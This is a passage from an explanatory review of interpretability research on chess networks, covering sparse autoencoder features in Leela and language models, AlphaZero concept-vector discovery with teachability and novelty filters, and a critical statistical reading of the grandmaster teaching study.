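| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7 | 85.8 |
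| Squares an opposing rook covers along its row | 99.3 | 23.8 |
| Squares where the opposing queen threatens mate | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| Squares of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100 | 8.6 |

The last feature is active only on squares of the king's colour, but on fewer than one in eleven of them, so that rule can hardly describe everything the feature tracks. A label can therefore have perfect precision and still be far too broad. Lin and colleagues suspect that the low recall figures come from *feature splitting*, where several narrow features divide up what people regard as one concept.

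They also tested whether the network uses its features. In one position White could checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. Switching off the "own pawn" feature on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. The results are so close that "own pawn on g2" seems a fair description of what the network uses, at least in this position.

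Another concept was more widely spread. The checkmate works because a bishop on d3 controls h7, and Lin and colleagues found this information in three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8. Blocking the flow of information from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the move's probability only to 23.4%. Pushing harder against the features lowered it to 0.7%, but this went beyond removing them and may also have disrupted other calculations.

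*Chessformer* (2026) reports similar findings for another chess network, Maia-3. Many of its 8,192 features correspond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. Lin and colleagues caution that some features they found in Leela are still hard to interpret, perhaps because the tools copy the network imperfectly, the network is opaque, or people do not understand the positions well enough.

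### How the units depend on the method

If these tools were finding a network's real units, different versions of the tool should find the same ones. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. In the autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 of them (43%) had no close match in the one with 768. Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its copies of the layer's activity, so the smaller one had missed some information.

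Larger autoencoders also broke up or combined what smaller ones had found. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 more basic features. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. These pieces explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. But a language model given descriptions of the pieces picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible units, and they are unsure whether such units exist.

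The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned. The autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features on a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others, and many of these unmatched features were still easy to interpret.

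Overlap increased with longer training and fell as the autoencoders got larger. The older type of autoencoder, which uses the penalty in the formula above, was more stable than TopK, and earlier studies of small autoencoders of that type had found that over 90% of features were shared between runs. Some of the instability therefore comes from the choice of autoencoder. Lin and colleagues used a TopK rule for Leela, so it would be useful to know how many of their features a second run would find.

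Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features recurring from run to run contribute most to rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial properties of the text. Their individual directions differ between runs, but they fall within the same regions of activation space. The same would be expected in the two-dimensional example if the points were spread evenly. Every run would find the plane, but the three arrows would be at different angles each time.

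### Bishops and knights

An agent's categories may also be broader than ours. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint on the search for concept vectors in AlphaZero, that the value output may merge bishops and knights into one category. Players usually value both at about three pawns, so a network that only had to estimate a game's result might lose little by treating them alike.

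Suppose the value output depended only on the total number of a player's bishops and knights. If the two numbers were independent and had equal variance, a probe given only this total would predict each of them with an $r^2$ of 0.5. A researcher might conclude that the network represents both concepts imperfectly, when it perfectly represents one broader concept. Chess players call that concept "minor piece", but other merged categories may have no human name.

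The conjecture can hold only for part of the network. Bishops and knights move differently, so the policy output must tell them apart, and both outputs draw on the same twenty layers. AlphaZero would therefore distinguish bishops from knights when choosing moves and ignore the difference when estimating the result, so its concepts would be finer for one output than for the other.

### A blurred vocabulary or none

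One reading of this evidence is that a network has a definite set of basic units, which current tools identify imperfectly. Karvonen and colleagues' probes detected pins and forks much better than any autoencoder feature did, so autoencoders miss information that a simple model can extract. Agreement between runs improves with longer training, as expected if the tools are slowly getting closer to the network's actual units. The "own pawn" feature in Leela behaves like a real unit, since switching it off has almost the same effect as removing the pawn.

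On the other reading, a layer has regions that matter to later layers but no fixed set of single-concept units, and the regions can be divided up in many equally good ways. This would explain why the regions reappear between runs while the directions do not, and why larger autoencoders disagree more. Paulo and Belrose lean this way, and describe the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the related philosophical question of whether features that researchers can pick out individually challenge holism, roughly the view that a part has its meaning only through its place in the whole.

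Unstable results alone are not enough to choose between these interpretations, because a poor tool would also produce unstable results. A better test is how later layers use the activations. If a later layer applies a threshold to the activations' component along $\mathbf{d}_1$, that direction has a role in the network that a rotated direction lacks, regardless of what an autoencoder finds. If later layers respond only to combinations, as the value output may do with bishops and knights, the combination is the better candidate for the basic unit.

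The answer may also differ between features. The first reading is well supported for simple, common features, such as a pawn on a particular square, but much less so for rare ones, which in language models are the least likely to reappear in another training run. One might also expect to find machine-only concepts among rare, abstract patterns. A feature in Leela that no player can name could be such a concept, or it could be an accident of one training run. A minimal check would be to train the network again from a different random start and see whether the feature reappears.

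## Finding AlphaZero's concepts without human labels

A sparse autoencoder finds patterns that recur in a layer's activations, whether or not they affect how the agent plays. Schut and colleagues instead collected positions where AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another, then looked for a direction in its activations that separates the two lines. This search uses no human labels, so it could find a concept that has no name.

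They chose this approach because earlier research mostly looked for concepts that machines and people share. Players who study AlphaZero's games by hand also tend to describe its moves with ideas they already have. As an example of what this can miss, Schut and colleagues cite the 37th move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it.

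### From a disagreement to two lines of play

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, because these are more likely to be complex. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 points apart in Elo, the chess rating system, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about 61% against the weaker one. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policy outputs favoured different moves. In the preprint, they report 3,974 such positions.

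The stronger and weaker versions can disagree because two moves are equally good, as in the Ruy Lopez position where AlphaZero's training runs split between two replies, so a disagreement does not prove that the stronger version has learned something the weaker one hasn't. To remove some of these cases, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search on each position and took the line it preferred, with the moves of both sides, and a worse line with a lower estimated value or fewer visits. They dropped the pair if the two lines had similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily.

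Schut and colleagues call a concept that motivates a sequence of moves a *dynamic concept*. In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

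### The sparsest vector that separates the lines

Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be the activations at a chosen layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^-$ the activations at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at step $j$. The concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the solution to

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}.$$

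Each constraint requires the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept as a worse line at the same step. $T$ is the length of the line, and $\tilde{T}$, the last step at which a worse line may branch off, is usually $T-5$. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the constraints cover every second step. Minimising $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, sets most entries to zero, which is how Schut and colleagues enforce their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

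As published, the problem has the trivial solution $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{0}$, which makes both sides of every constraint zero and has the smallest possible norm. A working version needs a margin, such as requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 higher. The size of the margin only rescales the solution.

Suppose a layer has three activations, and subtracting the worse line's activations from the preferred line's gives $(2, 1, 0)$ after one move and $(2, 0, 1)$ after two. With a margin of 1, the sparsest vector is $(0.5, 0, 0)$, so the concept depends only on the first activation. Now add another worse line, for which the difference is $(0, 1, 1)$. The old vector fails because it gives this difference a score of 0. The best vector is now $(0.25, 0.5, 0.5)$, which depends mostly on the other two activations.

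Schut and colleagues compare AlphaZero's preferred plan with several worse lines. The extra constraints rule out more vectors, which they expect to reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts. But the concept also depends on which worse lines the researchers choose, not only on the preferred plan.

The method will almost always find a vector that satisfies the constraints, even if AlphaZero preferred the line for several unrelated reasons. Such a vector exists, with any margin, whenever the differences between the lines are linearly independent. They usually are, because a line of ten positions with five branching points gives only about fifty constraints, while layer 19 of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations. Evidence that a vector represents a concept therefore has to come from how it behaves in other positions, but Schut and colleagues expected many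 of their vectors to apply to only one position.

Schut and colleagues distinguish active plans, which increase a concept, from prophylactic plans, which avoid increasing it, and reverse the inequality for the latter. Replacing $\mathbf{v}$ with $-\mathbf{v}$ turns one problem into the other without changing the norm, so the optimisation also doesn't distinguish pursuing something from avoiding it. For example, a plan that makes White's pieces more active and one that keeps them from becoming passive produce the same vector with opposite signs.

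### Checks on concepts with labels

Schut and colleagues also checked the optimisation by running it on concepts that people had already labelled. These were static concepts, which a single position either has or lacks, so each labelled position supplies a constraint. They report that the optimisation finds high-quality vectors from little data.

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also intervened on the network, using puzzles that test strategic ideas. They *amplified* a concept vector by pushing a layer's activations further in its direction and letting the later layers finish the calculation. If the network uses the vector to represent a strategic idea, amplifying it should make the network more likely to choose the move that fits the idea.

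Results on labelled concepts do not show how well the method works on unlabelled ones. A researcher who amplifies a vector for a known strategic theme knows which puzzles it should help with. For an unlabelled vector, the obvious test set is the positions that the vector picks out. Better play in those positions could mean that the vector represents a particular idea, or only that it pushes the activations towards whatever AlphaZero prefers.

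### The teachability filter

Schut and colleagues test whether a candidate vector stands for something that one agent can teach another. They look for new positions where the vector also scores the preferred line at least as high as a worse line at every step. They call these positions the concept's *prototypes* and randomly split them into training and test sets.

The student is an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero. The researchers measure how often its favourite move matches the favourite move of the teacher, the fully trained network:

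$$\text{overlap}(\pi_s, \pi_t) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max \pi_s(x) = \arg\max \pi_t(x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the move probabilities of the student and the teacher, and the bracket is 1 if their top moves agree and 0 otherwise. For each concept, the researchers pick the latest copy whose overlap is below 0.2, so the student can play chess but rarely finds the moves that go with the concept. They then train the student to match the teacher's move probabilities more closely on the training prototypes, and measure the overlap again on the test prototypes.

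A student might improve on any set of positions labelled by a stronger player, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They chose AlphaZero's games over human ones because AlphaZero's are of higher quality and closer to what the network saw in training. When the student was a copy of AlphaZero from training step 16,000, training on a concept's prototypes improved its play on the held-out prototypes much more than training on random positions did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

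This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing the student. Some rejected candidates may therefore be ones that even early copies played fairly well, rather than ones a student tried and failed to learn.

Students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The prototypes may be better teaching material, perhaps because they are positions where one plan is clearly better than another. That would explain part of the gain even if the students learned no specific concept. Schut and colleagues remark that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but the learning curves in their article compare prototypes with random positions. A stricter control would train the student on positions chosen with one concept's vector and test it on positions chosen with another's.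 If the gain were specific to the concept, most of it should disappear.

The vector is used only to select the positions the student trains on. The student learns to copy moves, and it might do so without forming the same direction in its own activations. The result therefore shows that the vector picks out positions from which a network can learn something useful and general, but not that the student has acquired the same concept. A researcher could partly test this by running the same optimisation on the student before and after training.

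### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

Every strong player may already know a concept that AlphaZero learned late and can teach. To look for concepts that people lack, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on grandmasters' games.

They first compared the two sets of games overall. They put the activations into a table, with one row for each position and one column for each activation, and calculated its *rank*, the number of independent directions its rows span. They treated the rank informally as a proxy for the number of concepts. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in the largest layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

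| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games cover 412 more directions than human games in layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, and 227 more in layer 23, which belongs to the policy output. So at least 412 independent directions in layer 19 appear in the sample of AlphaZero's games but not in the human sample. Schut and colleagues searched these two layers for concepts partly because of this result and partly because late layers tend to hold more complex concepts and influence the choice of move more.

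AlphaZero's games are longer than human games, so they might contain more kinds of position for reasons unrelated to understanding. Schut and colleagues answer that the input is no more varied for AlphaZero's games, since its rank is slightly lower. This answer is incomplete because a network can combine its inputs. Suppose the input records only whether White has both bishops and whether the position is open, and a later layer adds a unit that is on when both are true. Both properties occur in two samples of positions, but they occur together only in the second. The input has rank 2 in both samples, while the later layer has rank 2 in the first and rank 3 in the second. The extra direction reflects a combination that one set of players happened not to reach, though any strong player would understand it.

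Rank is also a crude proxy because it counts directions equally whether they vary a little or a lot, and it undercounts features in superposition. A larger sample might raise both figures, since some patterns occur less than once in 17,184 positions.

#### The novelty score

The novelty filter applies a similar comparison to each concept vector. *Singular value decomposition* finds a set of directions at right angles to one another that summarise a table of activations, ordered from the strongest to the weakest. Let $\mathbf{b}_i^h$ be the $i$-th strongest direction for human games and $\mathbf{b}_i^a$ the $i$-th strongest for AlphaZero's. The novelty score for a concept vector is

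$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \mathbf{b}_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\boldsymbol{\gamma}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i \mathbf{b}_i^a \Big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error left after rebuilding $\mathbf{v}$ as closely as possible from the $k$ strongest directions in human games. The second term is the same error for AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild $\mathbf{v}$ with less error.

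Each direction must have one entry per activation, as $\mathbf{v}$ does. If the table, with positions as rows, decomposes as $\mathbf{Z} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$, these directions are the columns of $\mathbf{V}$. The published formula uses the columns of $\mathbf{U}$, but these have one entry per position, so they cannot be added up to rebuild a concept vector.

Because the directions are at right angles and have length 1, the score simplifies to

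$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{b}_i^a)^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{b}_i^h)^2 .$$

For example, suppose $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$ in a layer with two activations. If $k = 1$ and the strongest direction is $(1, 0)$ in human games and $(0, 1)$ in AlphaZero's, the score is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. With $k = 2$, both sets of directions rebuild the vector perfectly and the score is 0, so the score can depend on $k$. Setting $k$ to the rank would favour the table with the higher rank. Schut and colleagues tried a range of values and kept a concept only if the error was smaller with AlphaZero's directions for every value.

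The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

#### What the score measures

Schut and colleagues describe the accepted concepts as better explained by "AZ's language (basis vectors)" than by human language. But both tables hold AlphaZero's activations and differ only in who played the games. The score therefore measures which patterns are common in which games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, and not what people know.

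This can produce errors in both directions. Grandmasters know how to force checkmate with a king, bishop and knight against a lone king, but the ending is rare in their games. If it were common in AlphaZero's games, a vector for the technique could pass the novelty filter although every grandmaster knows it. Conversely, a human game can reach a position with a strong plan that neither player noticed. AlphaZero's activations for that position may encode the plan, and the score would count it as part of the human vocabulary.

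Schut and colleagues still have a reasonable case for using a numerical measure of novelty. Judging novelty by eye is subjective, since almost any new idea in chess is related to a known one, such as a sacrifice for long-term advantage, but can still be new in the type of position where it applies. A description in words will also always resemble existing concepts, because the words come from them. Schut and colleagues wanted to avoid these disputes, and they then tested four grandmasters on puzzles based on the concepts. The grandmasters' scores are more direct evidence of what people did not know.

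### The form the method gives a concept

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of autoencoder is suited to concepts arranged in a particular way and tends to miss others. The older type, which uses a penalty, assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK autoencoders assume that concepts differ by angle and that each takes up the same number of dimensions. But some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. In the paper's experiments, autoencoders failed to recover concepts that violated their assumptions. A new design allowed for concepts that a flat boundary can't separate and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it recovered some that the others had missed.

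The same reasoning applies to concept vectors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat a concept as a direction from methods that treat it as a set of points, and notes that what it means to recover a concept depends on this choice. In chess, "more space" suits a direction, because a player can have more or less of it. A typical pawn formation is better described by points, because a position can resemble it closely or loosely but can't have twice as much of it as another position.

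Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a direction. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that they may miss non-linear concepts. They defend it by arguing that linear methods have extracted many complex concepts from many kinds of network, and that directions were good enough for their goal of finding some new concepts rather than all of them.

Sparsity also restricts the concept vectors. The optimisation always has a best solution with no more non-zero entries than constraints, which means at most about fifty of layer 19's 16,384 activations in the example of a ten-move line. Each activation belongs to one square of the board, so a vector with few entries would cover only some of the places where an idea such as provoking a weakness in the opponent's pawns can arise. This may favour concepts tied to particular squares, unless late activations no longer correspond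 to squares, as McGrath and colleagues suspect.

The constraints also require the preferred line to score at least as high at every step, but many good plans involve a temporary loss. A sacrifice gives up material for a later gain, so a concept like material would fail the constraints even if the plan's goal were to win material. The method could still find such a plan if the network's activations reflected the later gain from the start, as they seem to when a queen is about to be captured.

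The method gives one vector for each plan, but a plan can have several reasons behind it. If AlphaZero plays a move because it gains space and also stops an enemy knight from advancing, the vector may capture either reason or a mixture of the two, and the optimisation does not distinguish these cases. Schut and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest studying how several concepts combine.

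A concept vector might only track how well the player is doing. AlphaZero prefers lines that lead to positions with higher estimated values, so such a vector would tend to satisfy the constraints for almost any plan without capturing anything about chess strategy. The teachability filter offers some protection, because a vector that fits nearly every position would select prototypes much like random positions, and students should gain little extra from them. A vector that mixes this general direction with something more specific could still pass the filter.

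Work on Leela Chess Zero suggests that good and bad lines are hard to separate in an engine's activations. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* extends the idea of dynamic concepts to this engine. It trains an autoencoder on the starting position together with a later position from either a good or a worse line, with separate sets of features for what the two lines share and where they differ. A linear probe then uses the features to predict which kind of line a position came from. Its precision was 58.4% with all the features, against 50% for guessing if the two kinds are equally common. The features meant to capture differences reached 57.5%, only slightly better than the shared features at 54.1%. The paper also warns that its method of sampling worse lines may have biased the features, and recommends measuring how much this choice matters.

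These assumptions limit what Schut and colleagues' method can find, but they do not make its findings arbitrary. The contrast comes from AlphaZero's own preferences, so the vectors are tied more closely to its choice of moves than most autoencoder features are. The filters also reject nearly all of the vectors. However, the method does not check whether the surviving concepts depend on the researchers' choices. One could repeat the search with different inferior lines for comparison, or on a retrained AlphaZero, and see whether the resulting vectors select the same positions.

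### Relating new concepts to known ones

The vectors come without names, so Schut and colleagues tried to interpret them by fitting a graph that links them to labelled concepts, including strategic themes and terms from Stockfish's formula. Each link has a direction and a weight. The weight depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

They show the graph for one discovered concept, which they describe as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. In one of its prototypes, White moves a bishop to g5 to provoke the pawn move h6, then retreats the bishop. The weakness near Black's king allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later.

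The graph has a positive link from this concept to White's space and a negative link from space to the concept. Schut and colleagues explain that the plan increases White's space, which is easier when White has little to begin with. The concept and recapture have positive links in both directions. They think this may be because the plan involves winning back material in later moves.

The human-labelled concepts came in only after the search was over, so they had no influence on which vectors the optimisation found or which ones passed the filters. They do influence how people interpret a new concept, since every node in the graph with a recognisable meaning is a human one. The links to space, recapture and the other labelled concepts could describe the new concept completely only if it were a combination of known ideas. Otherwise, the graph would leave out the part that people don't already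 know.

A combination of known ideas can still be a new concept. Anyone who understands attacks can understand a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, but players still benefit from learning it as a separate pattern. Schut and colleagues similarly say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of human play. Their graph alone cannot confirm this, because its links show which concepts go together but not how they combine.

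The links may also be less specific than they look. Many plans that win material involve a recapture, so many dynamic concepts could have a positive link to recapture. The weights depend partly on how often concepts occur together, so they have the same problem as probes of correlated properties. Comparing one discovered concept's links with those of the other discovered concepts and of random vectors would show which links are specific to that concept.

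The labels for human concepts also need care. The node called "space" is a vector in AlphaZero's activations that corresponds to Stockfish's formula for space, and neither the vector nor the formula is quite what players mean by the word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words for machine concepts, partly to avoid this kind of confusion. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, whose activity roughly follows whether a text is positive or negative. They would call the machine's version sentiment$_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways no one has yet worked out. Kim also co-wrote the AlphaZero study.

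Hewitt and colleagues add that a useful word must be specific enough to be informative and general enough to apply in many situations. They consider a statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" too broad to help people predict or control what the system does. Schut and colleagues' description of the concept with the bishop on g5 is about as broad, and would fit many games between grandmasters. They concede that it is not immediately clear what the concept's prototypes have in common, or what makes them a distinct concept for AlphaZero. When they worked with the grandmasters, they gave no description and let the players learn from the positions and AlphaZero's moves.

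## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues wanted to teach players who already knew nearly everything people know about chess, because they have the best chance of learning something beyond it. They recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Hewitt and colleagues note that all four have won a world championship title, in open classical, open blitz or women's classical chess.

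### How the study worked

The study had three phases. In the first, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Each puzzle was a position that the concept vector had picked out as a prototype of the concept, and the player had to find the right continuation. In the second, the player studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero preferred. In the third, the player tried four new puzzles for each concept. Schut and colleagues split the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They asked the players to summarise their thinking at each stage but never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

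Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which matches three or four concepts with four puzzles in each of three phases. This total counts the first set twice, so each player attempted 24 or 32 different positions. No two players studied the same concept, because the researchers wanted to try as many concepts as possible.

Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if the player's answer agreed with AlphaZero's. In the preprint, they also marked the right move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This guards against lucky guesses but requires someone to judge the reasoning. A player could also lose a point for a move that was as good as AlphaZero's.

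### The scores

| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The published table lists the fourth player's result after teaching as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 of 16, as does the preprint's 44%.

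All four players improved, by five, three, two and one puzzles. But a player who solves 30% of such puzzles and learns nothing would often score two or three puzzles higher or lower on a second set of twelve. (The standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 12 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 2.2$ puzzles.) Only the first player's gain, nearly half of the total, is clearly larger than that. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen.

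Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Players solved more puzzles after teaching for eight of the thirteen concepts, the same number for three and fewer for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the result about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small for the counts. The thirteen changes add up to 11, and the two losses subtract at least 2, so the eight gains must add up to at least 13. The most even way to do this is five gains of 2 and three gains of 1, which gives a standard error of

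$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{13 \times 12}} \approx 0.32,$$

where $d_i$ is the change for concept $i$ and $\bar d$ the average change. Any other pattern gives a larger value. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still significant by the usual 5% standard. If both losses were of two puzzles, it would not be.

Schut and colleagues conclude that people could learn most of the concepts, but their results are weak evidence that the other five were harder to teach. If teaching had raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 46% for every concept, random variation alone would have produced almost exactly the split they found.

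| | More solved | No change | Fewer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected if every concept improved equally | 7.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Expected if teaching had no effect | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

A player may have got worse on a concept because it was hard to learn, or because the second set of puzzles happened to be harder. Four puzzles in each phase are too few to tell which.

### Other reasons for the improvement

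Because puzzles were allocated at random, neither phase should have harder puzzles on average, but in samples this small one phase could easily get harder puzzles by chance. The usual remedy is to give two players the same concept and swap their puzzle sets, so that the puzzles used to test one player are used to teach the other. That was impossible here because every player was given different concepts.

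The players may also have learned what kind of answer was usually correct. They missed three out of four puzzles in the first phase, then saw AlphaZero reject moves that looked natural. A player who learned only that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles would do better on the next set without grasping any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call priming. They reply that players at this level routinely look for hidden ideas, so a reminder should change little. That is plausible, though strong players may also be unusually quick to work out what a set of puzzles has in common.

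A control group that studied strong AlphaZero moves unrelated to the tested concepts would have helped. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison with their AI students, which learned more from prototypes than from random positions, but they did not make it with people. The size of the general effect among the grandmasters is therefore unknown. Puzzles based on those unrelated moves would also have helped to show whether the concepts were new. The players missed 39 of 52 puzzles before teaching, which might mean that they lacked the concepts, or only that AlphaZero's moves are hard to find in any complicated position.

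Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and call for a larger study. No replication seems to have been published yet. Lomasov and colleagues, who tested a chess network on shuffled starting positions, point out that the AlphaZero work used only standard chess. Puzzles from Chess960, which uses such positions, would be a natural next test for people too, since a player who had learned an idea rather than a typical arrangement of pieces should still be able to apply some of it.

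### A queen move to d2

The article describes one concept in detail, which its graph links to space and recapture. The player who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before teaching and two of the four afterwards. A player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two of four about 26% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of learning. The positions themselves give a better idea of what there was to learn.

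In one example, AlphaZero, playing White, moves its queen to d2 on move 21 (21.Qd2). The move attacks nothing. White then moves its rooks to h3 and f1. Its king is on b1, and on move 26 it advances the pawn in front of the king to b4. Black's queen captures the pawn with check, and the king moves into the corner. White then gives up a second pawn on f5 and a knight on d5, moves the h3 rook to a3, where it attacks the queen, and captures on a6 with a bishop. AlphaZero judges White to be better at the end of this line.

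The grandmaster missed the idea at first, and later explained 21.Qd2 in familiar terms. The queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects the pawn on f4, and will be well placed if White plays b4. The player called the plan of preparing b4 "not natural". Schut and colleagues agree that the advance goes against common principles, which put material and the king's safety first. It works here because it gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black.

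They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to serve longer-term aims. That description fits this puzzle and another in which White provokes a pawn move near Black's king, but a player could not work out 21.Qd2 from it alone.

The prototype in which White retreats the queen to c1, with the weakened black king on f8, shows more clearly what such a label loses. The concept's label is, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, which any strong player can do. It is harder to recognise that this position calls for it, when capturing on h5 looks obvious. The retreat eases the pressure on Black and takes many moves to bring a benefit, and Black can reorganise in the meantime. The label leaves out when to manoeuvre this way, which is probably most of what AlphaZero knows here and a grandmaster does not. The prototypes contain that information, though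 each also contains a great many irrelevant details.

The players commented favourably, calling the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one said AlphaZero's plan was hard to spot even after seeing it. These comments are direct testimony about novelty, which the novelty score could only estimate from games. However, the players were commenting on moves, and a surprising move can follow from a well-known idea.

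### What the players may have learned

If the improvement is real, it has at least three possible explanations. The players may have learned the concept that the vector represents. They may have learned a different concept that leads to the same moves in these puzzles. Or they may have learned no new concept and changed how much weight they give to old ones.

A few examples always fit more than one concept. After seeing the queen retreat to c1, a player might conclude that White should regroup on the other side of the board when the attack has stalled, or that White should improve its worst-placed piece before capturing anything. Both rules could lead to the same retreat, so a score based on matching moves can't distinguish them without a position where they lead to different moves. Asking players for their reasoning helps, but AlphaZero provides only lines of play, with no explanation to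 compare it with.

A change of weights could produce the same scores. Suppose a player and AlphaZero both judge positions only by space and king safety. One move gives 1 unit of space and 3 of safety, and another gives 4 of space and 1 of safety. The player counts safety double and prefers the first move, 7 to 6. AlphaZero counts space double and prefers the second, 9 to 5. If the player studies AlphaZero's choices and starts to count both properties equally, the second move wins 5 to 4. The player now agrees with AlphaZero without having learned to recognize anything new in a position.

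Schut and colleagues favour something close to this explanation. They conjecture that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. They also count such differences as superhuman knowledge, which they define to include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as well as knowledge that people lack. The success of the teaching therefore does not show whether the grandmasters learned a new concept or a new weighting of familiar ones, and the study was not designed to show this.

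The distinction is also less sharp inside the network than it is for the player. If space and king safety are directions in the activations, "twice space plus safety" is also a direction, and the search could return it as a single concept vector. The novelty filter should reject the simplest mixtures. If both properties vary widely in human games, the directions from those games can rebuild any fixed mixture of them, so the mixture won't count as novel once the comparison includes enough directions. Mixtures with changing weights would be harder to filter out. AlphaZero's weights probably depend on the position, since it doesn't give up the pawn in front of its king in every game.

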